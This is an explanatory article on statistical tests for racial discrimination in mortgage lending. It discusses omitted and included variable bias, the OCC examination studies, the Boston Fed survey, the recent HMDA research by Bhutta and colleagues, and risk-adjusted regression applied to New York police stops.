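Lung-Fei Lee's *Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models* (1980) showed that omitting a factor does not bias a logistic coefficient if the factor is independent of the included variable among cases with the same outcome. Independence among all cases is not enough. Dietrich reports that, for lending, Lee's results mean the race coefficient is too high if the omitted factor's effect on denial has the same sign as its correlation with race among applicants with the same decision, and too low if the signs differ.

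In linear regression, the correlation that matters is the one among all applicants. The table, based on Dietrich's summary, compares the two models when an omitted factor raises the chance of denial.

| Omitted factor among minority applicants | Error in linear coefficient | Error in logistic coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| More common | Too high | Either direction |
| Equally common | None | Toward zero |
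| Less common | Too low | Either direction |

Lee's condition explains why the coefficient fell from 1.10 to 0.85 in the example. Among denied applicants, 83% of those in group A had late payments, compared with 75% of those in group B. Among approved applicants, the figures were 36% and 25%. Group B has better payment records in both sets because the lender held it to a stricter standard. It denied some group B applicants with clean records that would have been good enough in group A, and it approved fewer of those with late payments. Late payments raise the chance of denial but are negatively correlated with membership of group B among applicants who received the same decision, so omitting them lowers the coefficient.

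Few analysts could use this rule to predict the direction of an error. They would need to know how the missing factor differs by race among denied applicants and among approved ones, and anyone with that information would probably have the factor itself. The rule describes a simple model with one omitted factor. Dietrich notes that it still holds when the regression includes other variables, provided that the omitted factor is independent of them among applicants of the same race with the same decision. Credit factors rarely meet that condition. For example, a bank might consider savings, employment and past delinquencies, which are likely to be related. Dietrich therefore turned to the records of actual examinations.

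### The OCC's 18 examinations

Dietrich, then an economist at the OCC, had access to information that outside researchers lack. For each examination, OCC staff reviewed the bank's lending policy and met its underwriters, the employees who assess applications, to find out which factors they considered and how. The staff then collected and cleaned the data and fitted a logistic regression for that bank alone. Dietrich used the final models from 18 examinations as his long regressions. These models had 31 race coefficients, since some banks had enough applicants from several minority groups to test each group separately.

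*Searching for Age and Gender Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (Dietrich and Johannsson, 2005) used data from 18 OCC examinations conducted between 1996 and 2001, probably the same ones.

Dietrich always kept the core variables, which were the HMDA data and, where the bank considered them, credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios. He treated all other variables as removable. Each examination had between two and 14 removable variables, for a total of 112. As a group, they significantly improved the model's fit in all 18 examinations, and in five they improved it more than the core variables did. This surprised Dietrich, because many people think the core variables largely determine lending decisions.

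He refitted each model, leaving out each removable variable in turn and then all of them at once, and compared the race coefficients with those from the long regression.

| Variables removed | Comparisons | Race estimate rose | Race estimate fell | t-statistic rose | t-statistic fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 189 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| All at once | 31 | 74.2% | 25.8% | 77.4% | 22.6% |

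The results for single variables offer little support for the common argument. If each change had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, 105 or more rises out of 189 would not be unusual. Dropping all the variables together produced a clearer tendency. One plausible reason is that when only one variable is missing, the others capture much of its effect, and what remains can be related to race in either direction. When all of them are missing, the regression no longer accounts for their shared association with race.

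Even so, removing all the variables lowered eight of the 31 race estimates, across six examinations. In four of the six, the same omission lowered the estimate for one minority group and raised it for another. An examiner who knew the direction of the error for Black applicants at one of these banks could not have assumed the same direction for another group, such as Hispanic applicants.

Omitting payment history, the example critics use most often, did not raise the race estimate as consistently as they would expect. Six of the models included the number of mortgage delinquencies, a direct measure of whether applicants had paid a previous home loan on time. Dropping it raised the race estimate in only 53% of cases and the t-statistic in 46%. Omitting compensating factors, which are strengths that can offset a weakness elsewhere in an application, always raised the race estimate. No other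 variable used in at least two examinations moved every estimate in the same direction.

Because many of these changes could have been small, Dietrich tested whether each one was statistically distinguishable from zero. When he removed one variable at a time, he found a significant upward bias in 38.1% of the comparisons and a significant downward bias in 24.3%. The remaining 71 of 189 showed no significant bias. Dietrich reports this share as 51.9% in his table and as more than half in his text, but 71 of 189 is 37.6%. The corrected figure strengthens his case because it means that most single omissions had a detectable effect. When he removed all the variables, the bias was significantly upward in 71.0% of cases and significantly downward in 22.6%.

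The test treats the short and long estimates as independent, although they come from the same applications. Dietrich argues that they are positively correlated, which would make the test conservative and his counts of significant bias too low. The 189 comparisons are also not independent of each other. Three examinations with many variables and several minority groups supplied 76 of them, so the percentages depend heavily on those examinations.

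### Missed and unnecessary file reviews

The OCC also uses its models to choose which loan files to read. A model estimates each applicant's probability of denial, and examiners look for decisions that don't fit this estimate, such as the denial of an applicant with a low probability or the approval of one with a high probability. These files can reveal errors in the data, legitimate reasons for the decision that the model omits, or specific examples of discrimination.

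Dietrich compared the files selected by the long regressions with those selected by short regressions, from which he had removed all the removable variables. He left race out of both. The long regressions selected 1,281 files. The short ones selected 1,800 but missed 254 of the 1,281, or 19.8%. The share missed ranged from 5.5% in one examination to 40.8% in another. Of the 1,800 files, 773 did not need review, about 43 per examination.

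The unnecessary files take up examiners' time, but the missed ones could change the conclusion of an examination. A file in which a bank denied a well-qualified minority applicant might be the best evidence of direct discrimination, and a short regression could leave that file off the list even if the regression's race coefficient were accurate. Knowing the direction of the coefficient's bias would not solve this problem.

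File reviews also produced the strongest evidence in favour of the common argument. In seven examinations, OCC staff had added what they learned from the files to the data before fitting the final model. Dietrich found that leaving this information out raised eight of the ten race estimates and lowered two. Their main change was to remove applications with unusual features that a standard model does not capture. For example, a bank can reject an applicant with excellent credit because the property fails to meet its requirements.

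Part of this pattern may come from the review procedure. Reviewers concentrate on decisions the model cannot explain, and if these include more denials of minority applicants, each legitimate explanation they find will tend to reduce the race estimate. Still, the result suggests that lenders have a reasonable point that facts in the files often account for part of a gap.

### From one bank to the whole market

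All of Dietrich's comparisons assume that the OCC's final models were correct. If underwriters also relied on a factor that was not in the written policy and never told the examiners about it, the long regressions were biased too. The short regressions could then have been closer to the truth, as the example with late payments and savings shows.

His use of logistic coefficients is another problem. If a bank did treat minority applicants worse, removing a strong predictor would have lowered the race estimate through the scale effect alone. Some of the falls he counted may therefore reflect little or no change in the predicted gap between groups, measured in percentage points. He reports the direction and significance of the changes in the coefficients, but not the changes in that gap.

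Nobody outside the OCC can check this, because the examination files are confidential. They are also more than two decades old, and lenders now rely much more on automated underwriting. The OCC deliberately sampled more denied applications than a random sample would contain, which biases an ordinary logistic regression. Dietrich reported in *The Effects of Choice-based Sampling and Small-sample Bias* (2001) that correcting for this would have changed the outcome of six of 29 tests for a racial effect in 16 examinations. The 2003 study includes the correction.

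Dietrich never removed credit scores from a model that used them, so the study also does not test the omission that matters most in public HMDA data. The common argument is strongest for this omission, because the racial gap in scores is large and a regression without them probably does overstate discrimination in the national data. The argument is weaker once the regression includes scores, debt ratios and loan-to-value ratios, because the factors still missing are more varied and their differences by race are harder to guess.

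Bhutta and colleagues checked the direction of the error from these remaining factors without observing them. Government-backed loan programmes use automated underwriting software that cannot take race into account. Among applicants with the same recorded factors, the software still recommended approval less often for minority applicants, which suggests that they were weaker on factors that the software considered but the researchers could not see, such as savings. The researchers also measured how strict each lender was with White applicants. Stricter lenders had larger residual gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero, as one would expect if lenders applied tough standards to the unseen factors.

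They concluded that the residual gaps, about two percentage points for Black applicants and one for Hispanic and Asian applicants, overstate direct discrimination. This supports Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's upper bound for the market as a whole, where unusual cases at individual banks tend to average out. It also supports their decision not to extend the bound to a single lender, because the unseen factors mattered far more at some lenders than at others. An examiner still has to find out which factors the bank considered.

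## What happened when researchers collected the missing variables?

Economists in the Federal Reserve System have added the missing variables to tests of American mortgage lending at least twice. In the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders for the information that HMDA data lacked. Almost 30 years later, Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential HMDA data, which by then included credit scores and debt ratios. Both times, the new variables accounted for much of the racial gap in denials, but not all of it.

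### The Boston survey

Lenders had blamed the gap in the 1990 HMDA data on missing factors such as credit history and debt. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) tested this explanation in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*. They asked lenders, underwriters and bank examiners what influences a mortgage decision, and listed 38 further variables, including debts, assets, late payments, bankruptcies, employment and the property's appraised value. They then surveyed the 131 Boston-area lenders that had received at least 25 applications in 1990.

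The survey covered every Black and Hispanic applicant at these lenders and 3,300 White applicants chosen at random. The researchers did not match White applicants to similar minority applicants, because matching would have required them to decide in advance which characteristics mattered. The Boston Fed was not the lenders' main regulator, so the researchers could not read the loan files and relied on the lenders' answers.

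After they removed refinancings, withdrawn applications and incomplete records, 3,062 applications were left. Lenders had denied 28.1% of the 722 Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3% of the 2,340 White applicants. The new data showed that the lenders were partly right about the reasons:

| | White, approved | White, denied | Black or Hispanic, approved | Black or Hispanic, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
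| Poor credit history | 14.6% | 38.9% | 23.4% | 51.5% |
| Median loan-to-value ratio | 77.3% | 83.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Median debt payments as a share of income | 33% | 37% | 34% | 38% |
| Median net worth | $93,000 | $75,000 | $39,000 | $33,000 |

Minority applicants had weaker credit histories and smaller down payments, and lenders denied people with those weaknesses more often. A public record of credit trouble, such as a bankruptcy, raised an average applicant's chance of denial from 14.5% to 31%. Denied minority applicants also had weaker files than denied White applicants, so most denials would have looked justified to an examiner reading one file at a time.

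Munnell and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression of denial on race and the other variables. They estimated that minority applicants with White applicants' characteristics would have been denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for White applicants. The ratio of minority to White denial rates fell from 2.7 to about 1.6.

The gap fell from about 18 percentage points to six, so the new variables accounted for roughly two-thirds of it. Other calculations give a smaller share. Bhutta and colleagues put the residual gap at about eight points in the revised version that Munnell and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996. Glennon and Stengel (1994), in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*, fitted separate regressions for White and minority applicants and attributed about half of the gap to differences in characteristics. Using minority applicants'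 characteristics for the comparison tends to give a larger residual gap, because a logistic coefficient implies a larger gap in percentage points among applicants with weak files.

Some added variables reduced the race coefficient, but it rose when Munnell and colleagues included an indicator for each of more than 500 census tracts. Their explanations for the rise are speculative, but the result suggests that lenders' caution about particular neighbourhoods did not produce the racial gap.

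### Objections and re-estimates

Critics soon proposed other missing factors. In 1995, Browne and Tootell, who had co-written the study, published new estimates addressing most of the objections. They had an obvious stake in the result, but other researchers could check their work because the Boston Fed had released most of the data. The table shows how the race coefficient changed. Their main regression differs slightly from the one in the 1992 paper.

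| Regression | Race coefficient (log-odds) | Odds ratio | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 0.62 | 1.86 | 4.37 |
| Adding whether the file contained unverifiable information | 0.57 | 1.77 | 3.76 |
| Adding whether credit history met the lender's guidelines | 0.47 | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Using a critic's corrected data | 0.55 | 1.73 | 3.78 |
| Leaving out two lenders with many minority applicants | 0.44 | 1.55 | 2.87 |

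Net worth had no statistically significant effect on denial in the survey data, although it differed so much between the groups that it had looked like a serious omission. Loan officers had advised the researchers not to collect it because the value of assets is hard to verify, and one claimed never to look at the back page of an application. David Horne of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, suggested checking the cash available for closing and the size of any gifts toward the purchase. The survey had covered liquid assets and whether a gift contributed to the down payment, and including these did not change the race effect. This reply is convincing because omitting a factor that lenders ignore causes no bias.

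Some files contained information that the lender could not verify. This problem was more common among minority applicants and greatly increased the chance of denial, but controlling for it lowered the race coefficient only from 0.62 to 0.57.

Minority applicants might also have gone to stricter banks. To check this, Munnell and colleagues measured each lender's strictness by its treatment of White applicants and added an indicator for tough lenders, which made almost no difference. In another regression, they gave every lender its own constant, and race remained significant. These tests account for lenders that are stricter with everyone, but not for a lender with its own rule about a factor such as debt ratios. Accounting for such rules would require a separate regression for each bank, like those in the OCC's examinations, but the 722 minority applicants were spread across too many lenders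 for that.

Horne argued that two lenders that actively sought minority customers accounted for the whole race effect. He had studied only lenders regulated by the FDIC, and these two received about half of those lenders' minority applications. Browne and Tootell replied that removing the two lenders left too few minority applicants for a fair test, and that the race effect remained significant even without them.

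Browne and Tootell gave Horne's objection less weight than their own figures warrant. In the full sample, removing the two lenders took out 126 applications, about 4% of the total, and lowered the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.44. None of the proposed missing factors reduced it as much. These lenders may have treated minority applicants worse than other lenders did, or their outreach may have attracted applicants with weaknesses that the survey missed. Browne and Tootell answered that the regression already accounted for applicants' finances, but it could account only for the weaknesses that the survey recorded.

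Horne also used notes from FDIC examiners, who had read the files of about 100 applicants who were denied even though their chance of denial was below 50% under the Boston model. He reported serious data errors in 57% of the files. Many of these were disagreements about classification. For example, he thought an applicant who turned down a lender's counteroffer should count as approved. With his corrections, the race coefficient was 0.55. Glennon and Stengel, of the OCC, also found that correcting the more obvious errors changed little. Race still had a large effect in several other versions of the regression they tried, some of which fitted better. They called their result a "qualified confirmation" because the available data could not resolve every objection.

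Critics also objected more broadly that almost every application has some unusual feature that no survey would record. Browne and Tootell replied that nobody had explained why these features should be less favourable for minority applicants. Dietrich's later work at the OCC weakens this reply, because most of the race estimates fell when OCC staff added information from loan files to their models.

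### The lender's own verdict

The most difficult dispute was over whether to include a survey question that asked if each applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines for approval. Munnell and colleagues left the answers out of their regressions, but critics included them. Bostic (1996) reports in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending* that the economist Mark Zandi found the racial difference fell by about half when these answers and those about unverifiable information were included.

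Adding the guidelines answer alone lowered the race coefficient in Browne and Tootell's regression by about a quarter. The effect of race in percentage points probably fell by a larger share, because adding a strong predictor to a logistic regression pushes the other coefficients away from zero, which would have offset some of the fall in the race coefficient.

There is a reasonable case for including the lender's answer. The survey sorted consumer credit histories into only six categories, while a lender could see which debts were late, how recently and perhaps why. If minority applicants had worse credit histories than White applicants in the same category, the lender's answer would reflect this, and omitting it would exaggerate the estimated effect of race.

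Browne and Tootell objected that the employees who completed the survey already knew whether the lender had approved the loan, so they could have marked applicants as failing the guidelines simply because the lender had denied them. They also found that high debts and high loan-to-value ratios made a failing mark more likely, although neither is part of a credit history. Minority applicants were also more likely to be marked as failing than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics (the race coefficient in the regression was 0.78). Browne and Tootell concluded that the answer was largely a proxy for the denial.

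Suppose a loan officer assesses 100 White and 100 Black applicants with identical credit histories. The officer marks 10 of the White applicants and 20 of the Black applicants as failing the guidelines, and denies those 30 people. Black applicants are twice as likely to be denied, for no legitimate reason. But a linear regression that controls for the officer's marks gives a race coefficient of zero, because the discrimination occurred in the marks and everyone with the same mark received the same decision.

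Neither side could settle the dispute with the survey data, because hidden weaknesses in the applications and biased judgement by lenders would both lead to more minority applicants being marked as failing the lender's guidelines. A better test would have been to have someone who did not know the applicants' race apply each lender's guidelines to the original files. The survey question took its wording from bank examiners, who can check the answer against a file, but the Boston researchers did not have access to the files.

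The dispute was mostly about the size of the race effect. With the guidelines answer included, minority applicants in the full sample still had 60% higher odds of denial than comparable White applicants. When Horne added this variable and the one for unverifiable information to a regression on his smaller sample of FDIC lenders, the race effect was statistically insignificant.

### Applications with flaws

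About 97% of minority applicants with unblemished files got their loans, but fewer than a fifth of all borrowers had such files. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders were more willing to overlook flaws in White applicants' files. Bostic reanalysed the data and also found significant racial differences, but only among "marginal" applicants. He found no significant differences among people with higher incomes or no credit problems. He thought this ruled out general discrimination, and that nobody could infer discrimination against marginal applicants without first excluding economic explanations.

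The pattern fits both interpretations. A biased officer can act on that bias more easily when a file contains a flaw that could justify a denial. Unrecorded strengths, such as a letter explaining a late payment, matter most when a file has a flaw to offset. In Dietrich's study of OCC examinations, omitting such compensating factors always raised the estimated effect of race.

Including those letters might not have resolved the question either. Some observers suspected that loan officers coached White applicants to obtain explanatory letters and correct their applications, but gave minority applicants less help. Browne and Tootell acknowledged that the Boston study provided no evidence about coaching. If such coaching occurred, an explanatory letter would be both a legitimate reason for approval and a result of unequal treatment.

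### Nine million applications

Once HMDA covered the main underwriting factors, researchers with access to the confidential file no longer needed a survey. Bhutta and colleagues used the applications from 2018 and 2019. They published the latest version of their study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 and again reported residual gaps of one to two percentage points. The detailed estimates below are from their March 2024 working paper.

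The researchers started with almost 15 million applications to buy or refinance an owner-occupied home. They kept applications for 30-year fixed-rate loans of standard size with complete data, and focused on the nearly nine million that had gone through one of three government-related automated underwriting systems. Lenders denied 18% of the Black applicants in this group and 8% of the White applicants.

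The table shows the gap relative to White applicants as the researchers added factors. The first five rows also include applications without a recommendation from one of the three systems.

| Factors in the regression | Black | Hispanic | Asian | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1% |
| Income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 13% |
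| Credit score added | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 21% |
| Loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios added | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 37% |
| Lender added | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Same factors, only applications with a software recommendation | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Software recommendation added | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 40% |

With only the information available in older HMDA data, the gap for Black applicants was 8.4 points. Bhutta and colleagues note that other recent studies without credit scores found gaps of 7 to 10 points. Adding the credit score reduced the gap by 3.4 points, and then adding the two ratios reduced it by another 1.8. The size of each reduction depends on the order in which the factors are added, because applicants with low scores also tend to have high ratios. If the ratios had been added first, they would probably have accounted for more of the total reduction and the score for less.

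The gap in denial rates between Asian and White applicants initially grew instead of shrinking. Controlling for income, loan amount and the other older variables almost tripled it, from 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. Asian applicants had higher average incomes than White applicants, which probably hid part of the gap in the raw denial rates.

Among applications with a software recommendation, controlling for that recommendation alone reduced the Black-White gap from 9.1 to 4.3 points. The race-blind software failed to recommend approval for 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants. Lenders often set stricter requirements than the software does, and the remaining controls account for those based on recorded factors such as credit scores.

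### Explanations for the last two points

The software's recommendations point to hidden risk mainly among Black applicants. The software recommended approval for Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than for White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The gap was zero for Hispanic applicants and 0.2 points for Asian applicants, yet lenders denied each of these groups about one point more often than comparable White applicants.

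Bhutta and colleagues' evidence about strict lenders is stronger but still limited. Among the 100 largest lenders, the strictest third had an average residual gap of 3.8 points for Black applicants, compared with 0.7 points for the least strict third. Stricter lenders' applicants did not appear riskier, judging by their recorded characteristics and the software's assessments. In a smaller group of lenders with repayment data, the stricter ones also had fewer delinquent loans, even after accounting for borrowers' recorded characteristics. This suggests that strict lenders were screening for real risks that the HMDA data omit.

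But the same degree of discrimination at every lender could also produce larger gaps at stricter lenders. Suppose every lender raised the odds of denial for Black applicants by 30%. A lender that denied 5% of comparable White applicants would have a gap of 1.4 percentage points, while one that denied 15% would have a gap of 3.7 points. The stricter lender's gap would be more than twice as large, even with no difference in hidden risk. The correlation supports the researchers' explanation but does not rule out discrimination.

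Lenders must also report reasons for denials, and they often attributed the excess denials to incomplete applications or problems verifying information. This revives the Boston dispute over unverifiable information. In a separate survey of mortgage borrowers, Black respondents were almost 10 percentage points more likely than comparable White respondents to report having to redo paperwork because of processing delays. If lenders gave minority applicants less help, an incomplete file could be partly the lender's fault. Bhutta and colleagues were also suspicious of lenders that cited credit history more often for minority applicants than for White applicants with the same score.

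The residual gap was much smaller than the eight points in the Boston study. Bhutta and colleagues attribute this mainly to better compliance with fair lending law, since both studies had detailed underwriting data. Differences in the markets covered probably do not explain most of the decline. The Boston sample consisted of conventional home purchase loans in one city, while the later study included refinancings and government-backed loans nationwide. In the later data, the Black residual gap was still only 2.3 points in the Northeast and 1.7 points for home purchases nationwide.

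### What a low R-squared shows

Even with all these variables, the main regression in the 2024 version of the study by Bhutta and colleagues left most of the variation in lenders' decisions unexplained, with an R-squared of 40.0%. Cornerstone Research cites the 2022 version's R-squared of 39.8% to argue that statistics alone cannot establish discrimination. The consultancy sells economic analysis and expert testimony for lawsuits, and it wrote its article for litigators, so it has a commercial interest in how courts treat such evidence.

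R-squared compares a regression's squared errors with those from predicting the average denial rate for everyone. It is 0% if the regression predicts no better than that average and 100% if it predicts every decision exactly. By the bias formula, unexplained variation lowers R-squared but doesn't bias the group coefficient if it is unrelated to group.

R-squared can be low even when the coefficient is correct. In the earlier example of the lender that reads only payment records, the long regression correctly gives a group coefficient of zero, but its R-squared is only 12%. Most of the variation in loan decisions is between applicants with the same payment record, some of whom get loans while others do not.

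A regression can also have a high R-squared and a wrong coefficient. Suppose another lender denies everyone whose debts exceed a limit, which is half of each group, and anyone with a recent bankruptcy. At every level of debt, 2% of group A and 8% of group B have a recent bankruptcy, but bankruptcies are missing from the data. A regression of denial on group and whether debts exceed the limit has an R-squared of 91%, yet it wrongly estimates that belonging to group B raises the chance of denial by three percentage points.

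Bhutta and colleagues' estimates also show no fixed relationship between R-squared and the size of the gaps. When they added the lender to the regression, R-squared rose from 37% to 41%, the Black gap shrank, and the Hispanic gap grew slightly. Restricting the sample to applications with a software recommendation reduced R-squared to 35% but changed the Black gap by only 0.3 points.

Horne made a similar argument about the Boston study. He pointed out that a rule predicting approval for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time, and that the model gave two-thirds of denied applicants less than a 50% chance of denial. Browne and Tootell correctly replied that a 20% chance of denial predicts that one in five such applicants will be denied, not that all will be approved. By this standard, their model did fairly well. Among applicants with a predicted denial rate of about 24%, for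 instance, lenders denied 24.5%.

Accurate predictions do not rule out omitted variable bias either. In the payment example, the short regression predicts the exact denial rates, 16% for group A and 22% for group B, but its group coefficient is entirely spurious. Munnell and colleagues had cited their model's good fit as one reason not to worry about missing variables, but this argument was no better than Horne's.

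A low R-squared leaves room for an important omitted factor. With 60% of the variation in denials unexplained, such a factor could have a large effect, but it would bias the race coefficient only if it also differed between comparable applicants of different races. The software recommendations provide evidence of such a difference for Black applicants but not for Hispanic applicants, even though the estimates for both groups come from the same regression and have the same R-squared.

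## When does adding more variables make the test worse?

A kitchen-sink regression, which controls for every variable in the lender's records to avoid omitting a relevant one, can give the wrong answer because some variables do not justify a gap between groups. Suppose a lender turns down people who went to certain high schools, mostly Black ones, even though the school a person attended has nothing to do with repayment. A regression that controls for school will attribute the extra denials to the schools and show no racial gap. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this error included-variable bias.

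Whether adding a variable makes the test worse depends on the type of discrimination claimed. A test for direct discrimination should control for the factors the lender actually used, even unjustified ones, while a test for indirect discrimination should control only for factors that are justified.

### The diploma in *Griggs*

Ayres used the *Griggs* case, in which Black workers challenged the Duke Power Company's diploma requirement, to explain the problem. He imagined a regression of the company's decisions on race that controlled for having a diploma, which would probably have shrunk the racial gap. But the workers were objecting to the diploma rule itself, so a smaller gap would have been consistent with their complaint that the rule shut them out.

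In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, the latest version of their 2019 paper, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turn this into a small model. Only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance rises with experience, from zero for the newest employee to 100% for the longest-serving. Race plays no part in the decision, and White and Black employees have the same average experience. If 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, the company promotes 35% of White employees and 15% of Black employees.

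A regression that correctly models experience and the diploma gives a race coefficient of zero. That is the right estimate of direct discrimination, because employees with the same experience and education have the same chance of promotion whatever their race. A regression that includes only experience gives a Black penalty of 20 percentage points, which measures the harm done by the diploma rule.

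The omitted variable formula gives the same 20 points. A diploma raises the chance of promotion by 50 points on average, and Black employees are 40 points less likely to have one, so leaving it out shifts the race coefficient by 0.50 × −0.40 = −0.20. This product is the quantity the court wanted to know, whereas in the earlier example of late payments a similar product was the error. The algebra is the same in both cases. The difference is that late payments help predict whether someone will repay a loan, while the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job.

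A similar requirement can be justified elsewhere. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a technology company that requires its software engineers to have a computer science degree. The rule excludes more Black than White candidates, but the degree teaches skills that the job uses, so an analyst testing for indirect discrimination could reasonably control for whether candidates have one.

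The problem also occurs in real studies. Ayres and a co-author re-examined a study of traffic stops by the Los Angeles Police Department and found controls with no plausible justification. Those controls made the department's effect on minorities look significantly smaller than it was, according to Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*.

### Redlining

Controlling for the variables the lender used can also fail as a test of direct discrimination. Suppose 80 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 White applicants want to buy in one neighbourhood. The lender doesn't want to do business where Black families live, so it denies 60% of applications there and 10% elsewhere. Overall, it denies 50 of the Black applicants and 20 of the White applicants. But it denies both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, so a regression that controls for neighbourhood gives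 a race coefficient of zero.

The lender in this example did use neighbourhood, so under the usual rule it belongs in the regression. But Jung and colleagues point out that controlling for neighbourhood would conceal exactly how a redlining lender discriminates. A factor therefore belongs in a test of direct discrimination only if the lender did not adopt it because of race. Grossman and colleagues think researchers often forget this condition. A researcher who adds a control implicitly accepts that the lender did not adopt that factor because of race, and a long list of controls can hide intentional discrimination carried out through one of them.

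Statistics on decisions cannot show whether the condition holds. A lender that avoided the same neighbourhood because of its flood risk could produce identical denial rates. Telling the two lenders apart requires evidence about why they avoided the neighbourhood, such as internal memos or a comparison with White neighbourhoods that flood as often. A zero coefficient on race in a regression that controls for neighbourhood is therefore little evidence of whether a suspected lender is redlining.

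### Tainted controls

A control is tainted if discrimination has already shaped it. The disputed "met guidelines" variable for Boston applicants may be tainted, since biased officers could have applied the guidelines more harshly to minority applicants. The debt-to-income ratio is a less obvious case. It includes the monthly payment on the new mortgage, which depends on the interest rate the lender quotes.

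Two applicants each earn $4,500 a month, pay $400 a month on other debts and want to borrow $300,000 for 30 years. The lender quotes the White applicant 6% and the Black applicant 7%, for no legitimate reason. Leaving aside taxes and insurance, their monthly mortgage payments are about $1,800 and $2,000, so their debt-to-income ratios are 49% and 53%. If the lender denies anyone above 50%, it turns down only the Black applicant. A regression that controls for the ratio treats this as a legitimate denial of someone with too much debt.

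Dropping the debt-to-income ratio would bring back omitted variable bias, because the ratio also includes the applicant's other debts. The analyst could instead recalculate everyone's ratio at the same interest rate. This works because the analyst knows that the interest rate distorts the ratio and can calculate by how much. It is much harder to correct for bias in an officer's judgement that a file is "incomplete".

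Discrimination by an employer can also taint an applicant's income by lowering it. The lender didn't cause this, so a test of the lender's direct discrimination should still control for income. For indirect discrimination, why the income is low matters less than whether income predicts repayment. The table applies these distinctions to factors that a lender used.

| Factor | Testing for direct discrimination | Testing for indirect discrimination |
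|---|---|---|
| Late payments, which predict default | Control | Control |
| High school, if it does not predict default | Control | Leave out |
| Neighbourhood, if the lender chose it because of race | Leave out | Control only as far as it predicts default |
| Debt ratio, if the lender inflated it for one group | Correct, then control | Correct, then control |

US agencies may need the right-hand column less often, because President Trump has ordered them to stop using disparate impact liability as far as they can (Banks et al., 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*).

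### Postcodes and capped coefficients

Few factors are as clear-cut as the diploma in the model. Jung and colleagues think that even in *Griggs*, a diploma probably predicted job performance a little. The standard example in lending is the postcode, which is a proxy for race because American cities are segregated. That is a reason to leave it out, but it may also contain real information about risk, for instance if local house prices are falling, which favors including it. Morse (2018) describes a similar case, in which a lender cannot see an applicant's wealth but can see the name of their high school, which correlates with wealth.

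Ayres proposed a compromise in which the analyst includes the doubtful variable but caps its coefficient at the level the evidence can justify. Suppose a lender is 12 percentage points more likely to deny applicants from one postcode, whatever their race, and 80% of group B but only 20% of group A live there. Suppose also that the extra risk in that postcode justifies a difference of only four points.

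| Treatment of postcode | Coefficient on postcode | Penalty for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | None | 7.2 points |
| Included with a cap | 4 points | 4.8 points |
| Included without a cap | 12 points | 0 |

With the cap, the lender gets credit for four of its 12 points. The other eight are unjustified. Group B is 60 points more likely to live in the postcode, so the unjustified points add 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 points to group B's denial rate.

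Jung and colleagues say that a specific cap is hard to determine and defend in practice. Data might show that loans in the postcode default two percentage points more often, but that does not translate directly into a justified difference in denials, because a lender with thin margins might reasonably react more strongly than one with wide margins. Each doubtful variable also needs its own cap, and negotiating them all with a bank would be impractical in algorithmic lending, where underwriting models often use thousands of variables (*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, 2025).

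### Comparing people of equal risk

Risk-adjusted regression, which Jung and colleagues developed, avoids setting the caps by hand. In lending, it would work as follows.

The analyst first fits a statistical model to the approved loans, because only those have a repayment record. The model uses everything known about the borrowers, including their postcode, to predict who defaults. The analyst then applies it to all the applicants, including those the lender denied, to predict each one's risk of default.

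Next, the analyst fits a regression in which that prediction replaces all the usual controls:

decision = constant + *d* × group + *b* × predicted risk + error

The coefficient *d* now compares applicants from different groups who are equally likely to default. Postcode can affect *d* only through predicted risk. If postcode doesn't improve the prediction, any denials the lender based on it remain in *d*. If it improves the prediction a little, controlling for risk removes only a little of their effect. The last step is a sensitivity analysis, which examines how far errors in the predicted risks could change the result.

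If denials do not rise with risk in a straight line, for instance because the lender uses a cutoff, the analyst may need to sort the predictions into bands or fit a curve.

The prediction model can include race, even in a test for discrimination. Jung and colleagues include it because omitting a protected attribute can make the predictions wrong for a whole group. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose. This choice has a drawback in lending, where the law forbids lenders to make the same calculation.

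### The New York police stops

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped pedestrian has a weapon may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. Frisks suit the method better than loans do because they have one clear purpose, protecting the officer, and the records show whether the officer found a weapon.

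Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, using frisks from 2008 and 2009. They applied it to about 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011 and compared frisk rates at equal predicted risk. The table gives the odds ratios from the 2019 version of the paper. A ratio of 1.0 would mean the same odds of being frisked as White pedestrians.

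| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Every recorded factor | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Predicted risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Predicted risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

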